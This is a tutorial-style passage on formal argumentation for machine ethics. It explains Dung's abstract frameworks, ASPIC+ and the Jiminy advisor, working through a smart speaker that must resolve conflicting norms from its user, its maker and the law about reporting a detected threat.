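# From structured arguments to permitted actions: building an abstract argumentation framework and computing its extensions

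## What the procedure does and the ideas it rests on

An artificial agent that works among people usually has several options, and several parties, called stakeholders, have norms about which one it should take. For example, a device's maker has a policy, its user has wishes, and the law sets requirements. When these norms favor different options, the agent needs a way to decide what to do.

One way comes from formal argumentation, a branch of AI research that represents the reasons for and against a claim as arguments and works out which of them survive the objections. The procedure has five steps:

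1. Write down the facts of the situation and the norms of each stakeholder.
2. Link facts and norms into arguments, each of which ends in a conclusion such as "report the threat".
3. Reduce the arguments to a graph, with one node per argument and an arrow wherever one argument defeats another.
4. Compute an extension, which is a set of arguments that can stand together.
5. Read from the conclusions in that set which options the agent may take.

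Stakeholders cannot be on call for every decision, so a knowledge engineer does part of the first step in advance by collecting their norms. When the agent meets a situation, it supplies the facts from its sensors and stored knowledge. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) works through the case of a smart speaker that has detected signs of a grave danger to society, while the norms of its user, its maker and the law conflict over what it should do.

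In Liao and colleagues' design, the agent does not run the full procedure for every decision. It first checks whether any stakeholder's norms bear on the situation, and if none do, it follows its ordinary program. It also skips the graph when the stakeholders' norms agree. In their example, a smart building that manages a hospital detects smoke and can either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If every stakeholder's norms favour the alarm, the building does not need the graph to decide.

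### From Dung's theory to the Jiminy advisor

Research on programs that argue goes back at least to the mid-1980s. According to *On the relationship between DeLP and ASPIC+* (Parsons and Cohen), the early systems differed in how they represented knowledge, built arguments, found conflicts and chose which conclusions to keep. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gave researchers a way to treat the last of these tasks separately. In Dung's theory, an argument has no internal structure, and all that matters is which arguments it attacks and which attack it.

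Dung took his principle from an old saying, that whoever has the last word laughs best, and illustrated it with an argument between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with the second's because it does not recognise his government. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, and so far neither side has won. Then the first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. Nobody answers this third argument, so it defeats the reply, and the first speaker's two arguments are accepted together. The calculation uses only three points for the arguments and three arrows for the attacks, and does not depend on whether the charge of terrorism is true.

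Ignoring the content of arguments made the theory very general, but Modgil and Prakken (2014) point out in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* that it does not explain how to build an argument from reasons, or what makes one argument conflict with another. Structured systems supply both. ASPIC+, which grew out of a European project that ran from 2004 to 2007, builds arguments as trees of premises and rules, derives the conflicts between them, and then applies Dung's theory to the resulting graph. Other systems do not use Dung's theory for that last step. Defeasible Logic Programming, as Parsons and Cohen describe it, selects its conclusions by a method Guillermo Simari proposed in 1989, before Dung's paper.

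*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019; first released in December 2018) later applied argumentation to moral disagreement. It proposed a component that advises an artificial agent much as the cricket advises Pinocchio. Each stakeholder has an "avatar" inside the agent, a stored set of norms that represents them in their absence, and the avatars together form a moral council. That version worked mostly with arguments whose internal structure was left unspecified, and broke ties with a ranking of values such as legality and privacy. The 2023 journal version added a full account of how to build the arguments from norms, and dropped the general ranking because the stakeholders may not agree on one.

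Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), summarises Jiminy as three successive attempts to resolve a disagreement, each made only if the earlier ones fail. The first is the procedure above, which builds the structured arguments, converts them to an abstract graph and computes an extension. The second pools the norms, so that a single argument can draw on the rules of several stakeholders. The third ranks the stakeholders, using rules that depend on the context. In the 2023 paper, Liao and colleagues begin by examining each stakeholder separately, so Alcaraz's first attempt is their second level.

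### Three arguments in a row

The core of Dung's theory fits on a graph of three nodes. The 2019 Jiminy paper supplies some content for it. A smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana in a place where possession is illegal, and it must decide whether to do nothing, alert the parents or alert the police as well. Three of the arguments in that example form a chain:

- **A**: The house should alert the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and illegal behaviour is a matter for the police.
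- **B**: If the smoking is for a medical purpose, nobody may infer from it that the behaviour is illegal.
- **C**: An observation shows that the smoking is recreational.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Intuitively A should stand, since the only objection to it has failed. Dung's definitions turn the intuition into a test. A framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation on AR that lists which argument attacks which. Take any set S of arguments from AR:

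- S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S *defends* an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of S attacks Y.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends every one of its members.

The chain has eight subsets. Three of them, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, contain a conflict. Of the other five, {A} fails because nothing in it attacks B, and {B} fails because nothing in it attacks C. That leaves {C}, {A, C} and the empty set, which passes because it has no members to defend.

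An extension in Dung's theory is an admissible set that also meets a further condition, which is fixed by a rule called a semantics. Under all the semantics Dung defined, an extension must contain every argument that it defends. The empty set fails this requirement because it defends C, which nothing attacks, but does not contain it. {C} fails too, because C defends A. The only admissible set left is {A, C}, so the house should alert the police. On a graph this small, it is quicker to accept every argument that has no attackers, remove the arguments those attack, and repeat. C is accepted first and B is removed, which leaves A with no attacker, so A is accepted too. Researchers say that C *reinstates* A.

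The full example adds two more arguments against A. The parents' argument is that alerting them is enough and the police should not be involved. The manufacturer's is that a company should do right by its customers and keep their conduct private. Each of these arguments attacks A and is attacked by it, so either side can defend itself, and the graph has two extensions, one that favours calling the police and one that opposes it. Liao and colleagues call such a split a moral dilemma when conflicting obligations cause it.

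The sources use the word "attack" differently. Dung called every arrow an attack. Later systems let some arguments take priority over others, so an attack on a stronger argument may fail. Modgil and Prakken therefore use "attack" for the basic conflict and "defeat" for an attack that succeeds once priorities are taken into account. The arrows in the graph of step three are defeats. The chain has no priorities, so every attack in it is also a defeat.

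Accepting an argument in this sense also differs from believing it. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives the example of a person who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing it. An extension also depends on what is in the graph. If the observation behind C is mistaken, A is still accepted until somebody enters an argument against C.

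### Obligations, permissions and three kinds of norm

The arguments use norms, which are rules with conditions, such as the rule that devices that collect user data should protect their users' privacy. A norm creates an obligation only when its condition holds, so a device that collects no data falls under this norm but has no obligation from it.

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, has a short notation for the results. O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, F*p* that *p* is forbidden and P*p* that *p* is permitted. Alcaraz sets out the usual equivalences, which express F and P in terms of O. F*p* is equivalent to O¬*p*, an obligation to avoid *p*, and P*p* is equivalent to ¬O¬*p*, the absence of that obligation.

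Jiminy uses three kinds of norms. Regulative norms state what ought to be done, such as protecting privacy or complying with the law. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the shop's manager. This norm turns a plain fact (someone left with an unpaid item) into an institutional one (someone stole), to which a regulative norm can then attach a duty. Permissive norms make exceptions to obligations. In Liao and colleagues' example, a professional must keep a client's secrets but may break confidence when the client is a threat to someone.

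Permissive norms need their own category because the equivalence for P*p* covers only one of two senses of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no accepted argument forbids it, and strongly permitted if an accepted argument allows it. Liao and colleagues cite the legal theorist Bulygin's observation that once a higher authority has permitted an act, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it. If an act is merely not prohibited, anyone with the standing to issue a prohibition could still prohibit it.

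This difference affects the procedure's output. Alcaraz writes that computing an extension "gives the legitimate actions that the agent can do". In the 2023 paper, if no dilemma remains, the output is instead a set of accepted obligations, which Liao and colleagues call a moral recommendation. That set can include "Protect the privacy of users", but accepting this obligation is not yet choosing between, say, deleting a recording and sending it to someone. Someone must still compare each available option with the accepted obligations and permissions, so reading off the permitted actions is a separate step.

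### Why not take a vote

Liao and colleagues reject two simpler methods: letting the stakeholders vote, and ranking them in a fixed order, for example with the law always first. A fixed order favors whoever comes first, and they do not want the law always to outrank the maker's image, or the user's personal wishes to outrank the regulators' guidelines. Alcaraz also objects to any method that takes separate verdicts, because a stakeholder who knows something decisive cannot use it to influence the others' positions.

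*Thirteen Challenges in Formal and Computational Argumentation* (Yu, van der Torre and Markovich) illustrates the difference between exchanging conclusions and exchanging reasons with a scene from the film *I, Robot*. Two cars have gone into a river, and a robot can save either a detective or a girl. If the robot and the detective exchange only conclusions, the robot says to save the detective, the detective says to save the girl, and the disagreement stays unresolved. If they exchange reasons, the detective says that the girl has more years ahead of her, and in the paper's version the robot can reply that she has an incurable cancer. That reply attacks the detective's reason, which voting could not do.

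How much argumentation improves on a vote depends on whether the stakeholders' arguments answer one another. In the smart home example, they do so only in part. The observation that the smoking is recreational defeats the medical objection, which a vote would not do, but it doesn't settle whether parental authority and customer privacy outweigh the law. To resolve this remaining conflict of values, the 2019 paper used a ranking with legality at the top. It considered two methods for comparing sets of values. One selected the extension in which the police are called, and the other did not choose between the two extensions. A simple majority of the three stakeholders would have decided against calling the police, since the family's and the manufacturer's avatars both argued against it.

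The stronger case for the procedure may be that its recommendations can be explained. To explain one, Liao and colleagues find the argument that supports it and follow the arrows in the graph back from there. For example, the house alerts the police because the smoking was illegal, and the medical exception does not apply because the smoking was recreational. They use the same graph to explain why the house did not choose another option, by finding what defeated the argument for it. They work through such explanations for the smart speaker but report no trial with users, so how well people can follow them remains untested.

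The main drawback is that someone has to write the norms down, so the agent can handle only situations that the stakeholders foresaw. Liao and colleagues admit this and reply that the law does not foresee everything either, and that engineers can amend the norms offline when a new kind of case turns up. That is a fair reply about the long run, but it does little to help an agent that meets a new case before the norms are amended.

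Alcaraz builds on Jiminy but is more critical of it. Generating the conflicts requires an extensive set of rules, and the agent has to construct arguments and compute an extension each time it decides. Jiminy also evaluates actions before the agent takes them, which is difficult when their consequences are uncertain. Transparency has drawbacks too. A manufacturer may not want to disclose how its product works or what it has agreed with its partners, and other stakeholders can use whatever it does disclose in their own arguments. The manufacturer therefore has a motive to provide as few norms as it can. The procedure will still return an extension when it has few norms to work from, and the graph won't show that arguments are missing.

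## Writing down the facts and norms and building the arguments

The smart speaker sits in a home, listens passively and stores what it records. Its recordings now contain signs of a danger in which many people could die. Liao and colleagues describe the situation with ten short statements, and every later step uses only these statements and their negations. Four of them form the context, the facts that all stakeholders take as given:

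- **w1**: The maker manufactured the speaker.
- **w2**: The speaker collects user data.
- **w3**: The data indicate a critical danger to society.
- **w4**: The maker is a registered company in Norway.

The statement **i1**, that the maker does business legally in Norway, is an institutional fact, so a constitutive norm must establish it. The other five statements describe things the speaker or its maker might have to do: comply with the law (**d1**), protect users' privacy (**d2**), report the threat (**d3**), comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation (**a1**), and collect data without users' explicit permission (**a2**).

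The three stakeholders supply two norms each:

| Stakeholder | Norm | In symbols | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A device from this maker should comply with the law. | w1 ⇒ d1 | regulative |
| Law | A company doing business legally in Norway should comply with the GDPR. | i1 ⇒ a1 | regulative |
| User | A device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy. | w2 ⇒ d2 | regulative |
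| User | A device with information about a grave danger to society should report it to the authorities. | w3 ⇒ d3 | regulative |
| Maker | A device that detects a potential critical danger should collect data without explicit permission. | w3 ⇒ a2 | regulative |
| Maker | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. | w4 ⇒ i1 | constitutive |

The example has no permissive norms. It also has no symbol for "ought", because the kind of norm indicates whether its conclusion is an obligation. When d2 is the conclusion of a regulative norm, it means that the speaker should protect privacy, not that it does.

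Stakeholders can state their norms without using symbols. A knowledge engineer can give each of them a table with situations in the rows and decisions in the columns, and ask for one tick per row. Anyone can fill this in, but it only works for a small, fixed number of situations. For more situations, the engineer can use one table that connects situations to features, such as "blasphemy" or "contract", and a second that connects features to decisions. Entries in the first table are constitutive norms, and entries in the second are regulative norms. Logical rules are more compact still, since one rule can replace several rows. Exceptions are probably the hardest part to collect. Alcaraz suggests that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, and those that reinstate it, may be more complex than writing down the norm.

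### Declaring the conflicts

Nothing in the symbols d2 and d3 shows that protecting privacy conflicts with reporting a threat. Someone has to declare it, and Liao and colleagues do so with a table of contraries that all stakeholders share:

| Statement | Statements that count against it |
|---|---|
| d1: comply with the law | d2, a2 |
| d2: protect privacy | d1, a2 |
| d3: report the threat | d2 |
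| a1: comply with the GDPR | a2 |
| a2: collect data without permission | a1, d2 |

Each statement also conflicts with its own negation. Three of the declared conflicts run both ways: d1 with d2, d2 with a2, and a1 with a2. The other two run only one way. Protecting privacy counts against reporting the threat, and collecting data without permission counts against complying with the law.

The paper puts a bar over a statement to denote the set of its contraries, a notation that is easy to read backwards. For example, d3 with a bar equals {d2}, which means that d2 counts against d3.

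### The five arguments

Each fact in the context is already a minimal argument, and Liao and colleagues label these W1 to W4. Applying a norm to a fact gives a larger argument. At this stage, each argument may use the norms of only one stakeholder, which leaves five:

| Argument | Premise | Norm applied | Conclusion | Sub-arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | w1 | w1 ⇒ d1 (law) | The speaker should comply with the law. | W1, A1 |
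| A2 | w2 | w2 ⇒ d2 (user) | The speaker should protect privacy. | W2, A2 |
| A3 | w3 | w3 ⇒ d3 (user) | The speaker should report the threat. | W3, A3 |
| A4 | w4 | w4 ⇒ i1 (maker) | The maker does business legally in Norway. | W4, A4 |
| A5 | w3 | w3 ⇒ a2 (maker) | The speaker should collect data without permission. | W3, A5 |

By convention, every argument is one of its own sub-arguments. The GDPR norm does not appear in the table because only the maker's norm leads to its condition, i1. The law's own norms therefore cannot produce an argument for complying with the GDPR, and that argument appears only when the stakeholders pool their norms.

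The contraries determine the attacks. One argument attacks another if its conclusion counts against the conclusion of the other argument or of any of its sub-arguments. This gives six attacks. A1 and A2 attack each other, as do A2 and A5. A5 also attacks A1, and A2 attacks A3. A1 does not attack A5, because the table does not list d1 as counting against a2. A4 neither attacks nor is attacked by any argument, but any attack on A4 would also be an attack on every longer argument built on it. The arguments and attacks form the structured argumentation graph.

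### The general recipe

ASPIC+ offers more components for building arguments than the speaker needs. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, describes it as a framework in which the user chooses the language, rules and premises.

Rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion whenever its conditions hold, as in "a bachelor is not married". A defeasible rule only creates a presumption, as in "witnesses usually speak the truth". Premises are either axioms, which nobody may attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to challenge. Any premise is an argument by itself. If there is an argument for each condition of a rule, one can apply the rule to build a larger argument, and repeat this step any finite number of times.

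An opponent has three ways to attack an argument such as "The speaker has recorded plans for a bombing, so it should call the police."

- **Undermining** attacks an ordinary premise: "The voices came from a television drama, so there are no such plans."
- **Rebutting** attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule: "The users are entitled to privacy, so the speaker should not call the police."
- **Undercutting** attacks the use of a defeasible rule: "The police already have the recording, so the plans are no reason for the speaker to call."

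The undercutting reply does not imply that calling would be wrong, and there might still be another reason to call. The engineer names the rule so that an undercutting argument can conclude that the rule does not apply. Strict rules cannot be rebutted or undercut. For example, someone who denies that a man is unmarried has to deny that he is a bachelor, so the attack must target an earlier part of the argument.

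Liao and colleagues use only part of this. They treat every norm as defeasible and every fact in the context as certain, and they allow only rebutting attacks. This keeps the system simple, but it has two drawbacks.

The first is that no stakeholder can dispute w3. If the speaker has mistaken a television drama for a conspiracy, nobody can build an argument that it has. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that whether something legally constitutes a threat is open to debate, and say they treated it as a fact to keep the example short. An engineer who wants it to be debatable could enter only what the device observed, such as "the speaker recorded words that match a threat", and add a constitutive norm under which such words count as a threat. Another stakeholder could then supply a constitutive norm with the opposite conclusion.

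The other drawback is that the 2023 system cannot express exceptions as undercutting attacks. In ASPIC+, the medical objection from the smart home example is such an attack, because it denies only the inference from smoking to illegality. In the 2023 system, someone would have to rewrite the objection as a competing conclusion, for instance that smoking for a medical purpose counts as legal, which is a stronger claim.

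Norms are written as defeasible rules, which run only from conditions to conclusion, because if-then sentences of classical logic can be reversed. From "if the speaker has found a threat, it should report it", classical logic yields "if it is not the case that the speaker should report a threat, it has not found one". We could then infer what the microphone recorded from a judgment about duties. Prakken notes that some philosophers reject classical logic for practical reasoning because reasons for action do not reverse in this way.

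### Three limits on applying norms

Deriving an obligation from a norm whose condition holds is called *detachment*. Liao and colleagues let the agent apply constitutive norms as many times as it can, each time adding the new institutional facts to what it already has. The agent then applies the regulative and permissive norms once. They rule out three other kinds of inference.

Liao and colleagues do not allow **reasoning by cases**, because it complicates the system and requires more computation. Suppose one norm forbids radios in the park and another forbids them in the classroom. A person who knows only that they are in one of the two places could reason that radios are forbidden either way. In this system, an agent that is unsure which of two conditions holds derives nothing from either norm, even when both lead to the same duty. If such uncertainty is likely, the engineer should write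 a separate norm for it.

**Obligations may not be chained**, meaning that an obligation may not serve as the condition of another norm. Liao and colleagues rule out chaining because it leads to well-known paradoxes and because the logics that can handle it require more computation. In one of these paradoxes, from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. With chaining, his duty to go produces a duty to tell them, while the fact that he stays at home produces a duty not to. Without chaining, he has only his original duty to go and the duty not to tell them.

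The ban on chaining can also hide a conflict. *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) discusses an example by Hansen in which you are invited to a party. Your friend says that if you go, you should drive. An acquaintance says that if you go, you should have a drink. Your mother says that if you drink, you should not drive. With chaining, going to the party creates a duty to drink, which in turn creates a duty not to drive, and this conflicts with your friend's request. Without chaining, your mother's norm does not apply, because you ought to drink but have not yet done so. The agent would then derive duties to drink and to drive, with no conflict between them. If it ran the procedure again after drinking, it would find the conflict, but too late to avoid breaking one of the norms.

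Even so, da Costa Pereira and colleagues regard chaining as a drawback of Prakken and Sartor's earlier legal argumentation system. They think this style of inference suits default reasoning and logic programs better than norms. For an agent that acts step by step, the practical remedy is to declare the conflict between drinking and driving directly.

**No constitutive norms inside obligations.** This ban prevents a kind of wishful thinking. Change the speaker example so that the maker is not registered in Norway, and add a norm that obliges it to register. Without the ban, the agent could reason as follows:

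1. The maker ought to be registered in Norway.
2. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there.
3. So the maker is doing business legally in Norway.

The conclusion is false, since the maker has not registered. Because i1 is the condition of the GDPR norm, the agent could then derive a duty from a legal status that the maker does not have.

A single clause in the definition of an argument enforces both this ban and the ban on chaining. The arguments that supply the conditions of any norm must end in plain or institutional facts, so an argument that ends in "ought to register" cannot supply the condition "is registered".

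This ban also blocks some harmless inferences. Sending a recording to the police presumably counts as disclosing personal data, but the agent cannot infer a duty to disclose the data from a duty to send the recording. It therefore cannot discover that the duty to send the recording conflicts with a duty not to disclose the data. The table of contraries must already include this conflict, so mistakes in the table matter a great deal.

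### Arguments from goals and values

A3 contains a fact and a norm as reasons to report the threat, but not the purpose of reporting it. Another tradition builds arguments for actions from the purposes of those actions. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, start from the observation that someone can accept the premises of a practical argument and still reasonably reject its conclusion, because there may be another way to reach the goal, or the action may rule out something better or have bad side effects.

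Atkinson and colleagues build on the work of the philosopher Douglas Walton, who treats an argument for an action as a presumption that stands only if a set of *critical questions* can be answered satisfactorily. They divide what Walton calls a "goal" into the state an action brings about, the goal itself and the value behind it. In their example, a man in Liverpool plans to catch a train to London, where a friend is about to leave for Australia. He could justify the trip by the state (being in London by 4.30), the goal (seeing his friend before he leaves) or the value (friendship). Each justification has different alternatives. He could also reach London by car, he could see his friend at Heathrow without going into London, and a phone call might be enough for the friendship.

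Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, state the resulting scheme in five parts, given here with the speaker's case in parentheses. In the present circumstances (the speaker has recorded plans for a bombing), the speaker should perform an action (report them), which will lead to new circumstances (the police have the recording), which will realise a goal (the bombing does not happen), which will promote a value (public safety). In the negative version, the speaker should not perform an action because it would demote a value.

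The scheme comes with seventeen critical questions, which belong to three stages of reasoning:

- Eight concern the *formulation of the problem*, such as whether the action is possible, whether it has the stated consequences and whether the value is legitimate.
- Two concern the *actual situation*: whether the circumstances are as described, and whether other agents will play their part. The second of these matters for the speaker, since a report prevents nothing if the police ignore it.
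- Seven concern the *choice of action*, including other ways to reach the same goal and side effects on other values.

Norms suit cases in which stakeholders already have rules and want the agent to follow them without first predicting the outcome. Legal duties are the clearest example. The goal-based scheme is better when nobody has written a rule for the situation, when there are several ways to reach the same end, or when success depends on what others do. It also needs more information, because someone has to model which combinations of actions lead to which states, and which values each change promotes or demotes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon then use an ordering of values to choose between the surviving arguments, while Liao and colleagues do not use one.

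The two approaches can also be combined. Prakken treats argument schemes as defeasible rules and critical questions as pointers to possible attacks, so arguments from purposes and arguments from norms can go in the same ASPIC+ graph. An engineer who uses only norms can still ask stakeholders the critical questions while collecting them. For instance, asking the user whether there is another way to avert the danger might produce a norm about warning the household first.

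### Checks on the finished model

The later steps still run when the model is faulty, so someone has to check for mistakes at this step, and the speaker example shows where to look.

The first step is to list everything the device can do and check that the language has a term for each option. The tables that Liao and colleagues propose for collecting norms include alerting the household as an option, but none of the ten statements corresponds to it. As a result, no argument can recommend or forbid it, and it is weakly permitted by default, whatever the stakeholders think of it.

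The next step is to check whether the device can do both options in each pair. The speaker's five options make ten pairs, and the table declares a conflict in five of them. Most of the others look compatible, but reporting the threat may conflict with complying with the GDPR, because passing a household's recordings to the police is a use of personal data. A lawyer should confirm that the two are compatible. The declared conflicts need checking too. The table makes complying with the law incompatible with protecting privacy, although the GDPR is a law that protects privacy. This is acceptable in an illustration, since Liao and colleagues say they do not aim to settle the speaker's dilemma, but a real device would need a better justification.

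One-way contraries need a justification. Prakken explains that in ASPIC+ they are mainly used for assumptions that hold only in the absence of contrary evidence. For example, the assumption might be that a user has not consented to being recorded by a device. Evidence of consent attacks this assumption without being attacked in return.

Neither of the speaker's one-way contraries fits this pattern. Liao and colleagues say that privacy conflicts with reporting because threats are information collected from users, but that reason supports an attack in either direction equally well. Yet A2 attacks A3 and A3 cannot attack back, even though both arguments come from the same user. Similarly, the maker's argument for collecting data without permission attacks the law's argument for compliance, which cannot attack back. Perhaps the GDPR is meant to provide the counterattack, since a1 does count against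 a2, but at this stage no argument concludes a1. If nobody can explain why a conflict runs only one way, the engineer should declare it in both directions.

The last step is to look for norms that no argument uses. Some are unused only because their conditions do not hold in the present context, but the GDPR norm is unused because its condition depends on another stakeholder's norm. If it should be possible to build this argument from the law's norms alone, they must include a constitutive norm about what counts as doing business in Norway.

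## Turning the structured arguments into an abstract graph

The speaker now has nine arguments: W1 to W4 for the facts, and A1 to A5 for what the norms add to them. Six attacks connect them. To work out which arguments can stand together, the agent needs only a list of nodes and a list of arrows. A program can produce both from the facts, the norms, the table of contraries and a ranking of arguments:

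1. **List the arguments.** Enter each fact as an argument. Then find the norms whose conditions are all conclusions of arguments already on the list, add the arguments they produce, and repeat until a pass adds nothing new. The limits on chaining and on mixing stakeholders' norms still apply.
2. **Find the attacks.** Take every ordered pair of arguments X and Y and go through the sub-arguments of Y, including Y itself. Wherever X's conclusion counts against the conclusion of a sub-argument Y′, record the triple (X, Y, Y′).
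3. **Apply the priorities.** For each triple, compare X with Y′, the sub-argument under attack. If X is strong enough, X defeats Y.
4. **Strip the graph.** Give every argument a number, draw one arrow from X to Y wherever X defeats Y, and drop everything else.

The first step can run forever. If one constitutive norm says that licensed firms count as legal businesses, and another says that legal businesses count as licensed firms, each pass adds a longer argument that repeats the cycle. The program should therefore reject any argument whose conclusion already appears in one of its sub-arguments. This loses nothing, because whatever defeats the shorter argument also defeats the longer one.

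### Which attacks succeed

In ASPIC+, a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacked sub-argument is strictly stronger than the attacker. Undercutting attacks always succeed, because they state an exception to a rule. The user of the framework supplies the ranking of arguments by strength.

Liao and colleagues rank arguments by the kind of statement they end in. Facts from the context outrank institutional facts and obligations. Institutional facts and permissions both outrank obligations.

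Facts come first because a duty cannot undo what has happened. Suppose the speaker has already sent a recording to a stranger, so the context includes the fact that it did not protect privacy. A2 still concludes that the speaker should protect privacy. The fact defeats A2, but A2 does not defeat the fact. The speaker's advice therefore omits a duty it has already broken, since it can no longer act on that duty, though the duty may still count when someone assigns blame.

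Permissions outrank obligations because permissive norms make exceptions. If the law allowed devices to leave privacy unprotected once they had found a threat, the argument for that permission would defeat A2, and A2 would not defeat it.

Two obligations are equally strong, so an attack between them always succeeds. Permissions, however, are not comparable with each other. Liao and colleagues require an attacker to be at least as strong as its target, so an attack between two permissions fails. They chose this test deliberately, since permission to report does not conflict with permission not to report. ASPIC+ has a less strict test that lets attacks between incomparable arguments succeed, so if an engineer enters the same norms into standard ASPIC+ software, the two permissions will defeat each other.

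### The speaker's graph

A1, A2, A3 and A5 all end in obligations, so all six attacks become defeats:

| Node | Conclusion on record | Defeats | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | comply with the law | A2 | A2, A5 |
| A2 | protect privacy | A1, A3, A5 | A1, A5 |
| A3 | report the threat | none | A2 |
| A4 | the maker does business legally in Norway | none | none |
| A5 | collect data without permission | A1, A2 | A2 |

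The four fact nodes have no arrows, and Liao and colleagues leave them out of their diagrams.

The arrow from A2 to A3 exists before the stakeholders' arguments are merged into one graph, because both arguments come from the user. Merging adds the other five arrows but cannot remove any, since whether X defeats Y depends only on X, Y, the contraries and the ranking. An engineer who adds a fourth stakeholder can therefore keep the old graph and check only the pairs that include a new argument.

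In the 2023 paper, Liao and colleagues derive all six defeats one by one, but their summary lists only five, omitting the arrow from A2 to A5. Their diagrams confirm that the arrow belongs there, because they show two sets of arguments that can stand together, apart from the facts: {A3, A4, A5} and {A2, A4}. The second set is possible only with the sixth arrow, since A5 defeats A2 and only A2 itself can defend A2 against A5. With only the five listed defeats, the first set would be the only one, so the dilemma would disappear and the speaker would collect data without permission.

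### Turning weak attacks round

Deleting a failed attack is harmless when two arguments attack each other, because the stronger argument's attack remains. If only the weaker argument attacks, deletion leaves no attack between them, so the graph no longer shows that they conflict.

The speaker has such a conflict, because A2 attacks A3 and A3 cannot attack back. If the user ranks reporting threats above protecting privacy, the attack from A2 fails. If the program then deletes that attack, no arrow connects the two arguments, and both could enter the same extension. The speaker would then have to both protect privacy and report the threat, which are incompatible according to the table of contraries.

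Liao and colleagues avoid this with *reverse defeats*. If an argument attacks the conclusion of a stronger one, the stronger argument defeats the attacker, along with every longer argument that contains the attacker. In the example, the arrow from A2 to A3 becomes an arrow from A3 to A2.

The idea comes from ABA+, a system that ranks the assumptions behind arguments. According to *Properties of ABA+ for Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (2016), ABA+ reverses an attack whenever the attacker relies on an assumption ranked below the one it attacks.

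Under the default ranking, all the conflicting arguments are equally strong, so the speaker's graph has no reverse defeats. These defeats appear once one obligation ranks above another, as happens when the Jiminy ranks the stakeholders.

### From ranked norms to ranked arguments

An engineer may want some norms to outrank others of the same kind, for instance a statute over a company policy. Because an argument can contain several norms, a ranking of norms does not by itself determine which argument is stronger. There are two common ways to compare arguments using such a ranking. The *last-link* principle compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument. The *weakest-link* principle compares all the defeasible rules and any uncertain premises.

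Prakken shows how they can disagree with the case of a professor who snores in the university library. There are three rules, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **d1**: Someone who snores is misbehaving.
- **d3**: Professors must not be denied access.
- **d2**: Someone who misbehaves must be denied access.

One argument goes from snoring to misbehaviour (d1) and from misbehaviour to denying access (d2). The other goes from being a professor to not denying access (d3). Under the last-link principle, d2 is compared with d3 and ranks higher, so the first argument wins and the professor has to leave. Under the weakest-link principle, the first argument is ranked by its weakest rule, d1, which is below d3, so the professor stays.

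Prakken reports that some researchers prefer last-link here, and for legal and other norms generally. The conflict is between the two rules about access, and d1 only settles whether the person misbehaved. He then gives an example with the same structure about a different subject. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots probably like whisky, but people who love fitness probably don't. In this example the weakest-link principle seems better, because any doubt about whether the person is Scottish is also a reason to doubt that they like whisky.

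An agent like the speaker needs both kinds of reasoning. Its arguments for obligations end in a regulative norm, but the constitutive norms before it may classify uncertain evidence, for example by counting certain recorded words as a threat. Under last-link, a strong duty to report would beat a slightly weaker duty of privacy however doubtful that classification was. The engineer should know about this drawback. It does not affect the speaker's present arguments, because each contains a single norm and the two principles therefore give the same result.

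Choosing "weakest-link" does not fully settle the matter either, because there is more than one way to compare two sets of rules. Modgil and Prakken, in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), describe two:

- On the **elitist** comparison, a set is weaker if it contains some rule that ranks below every rule in the other set.
- On the **democratic** comparison, a set is weaker if every rule in it ranks below some rule in the other set.

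The result for the professor above uses the elitist comparison. If the facts are certain, the democratic comparison reverses it. The professor's argument is then weaker because its only rule, d3, ranks below d2, while the argument for denying access is not weaker because d2 does not rank below d3. A specification therefore has to name the comparison as well as the principle.

The elitist comparison can also fail to distinguish arguments that share a rule. Suppose two arguments start with the same doubtful rule, and then one continues with a strong rule and the other with a mediocre one. Neither counts as weaker, because the doubtful rule does not rank below itself. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) discusses a variant that ignores shared rules, so only the strong and mediocre rules are compared. Under this variant, an argument's strength depends on which argument it is compared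 with, so the program cannot store a single strength for each argument.

### Comparing at the point of attack

Step three compares the attacker with the sub-argument it attacks, not with the whole argument. The library example shows what goes wrong otherwise. We add a fourth rule to it: someone who falls asleep because of an illness is not misbehaving. This rule ranks above d1 but below d2. The professor is ill, and the library uses the last-link principle.

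The argument from illness defeats the sub-argument for misbehaviour, which ends in d1, but is weaker than the whole argument for denying access, which ends in d2. A program that compared it with the whole argument would reject the claim that the professor misbehaved, yet still deny access because of that misbehaviour. If the program compares it with the sub-argument instead, the argument from illness defeats both the sub-argument and the whole argument.

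Prakken uses an example of this form to argue against *preference-based argumentation frameworks*, which add a ranking to a graph whose nodes have no inner structure. Such a graph does not record which part of an argument an attack targets, so we cannot tell which comparison to make. We therefore have to apply the priorities before removing the arguments' inner structure.

### What to keep on record

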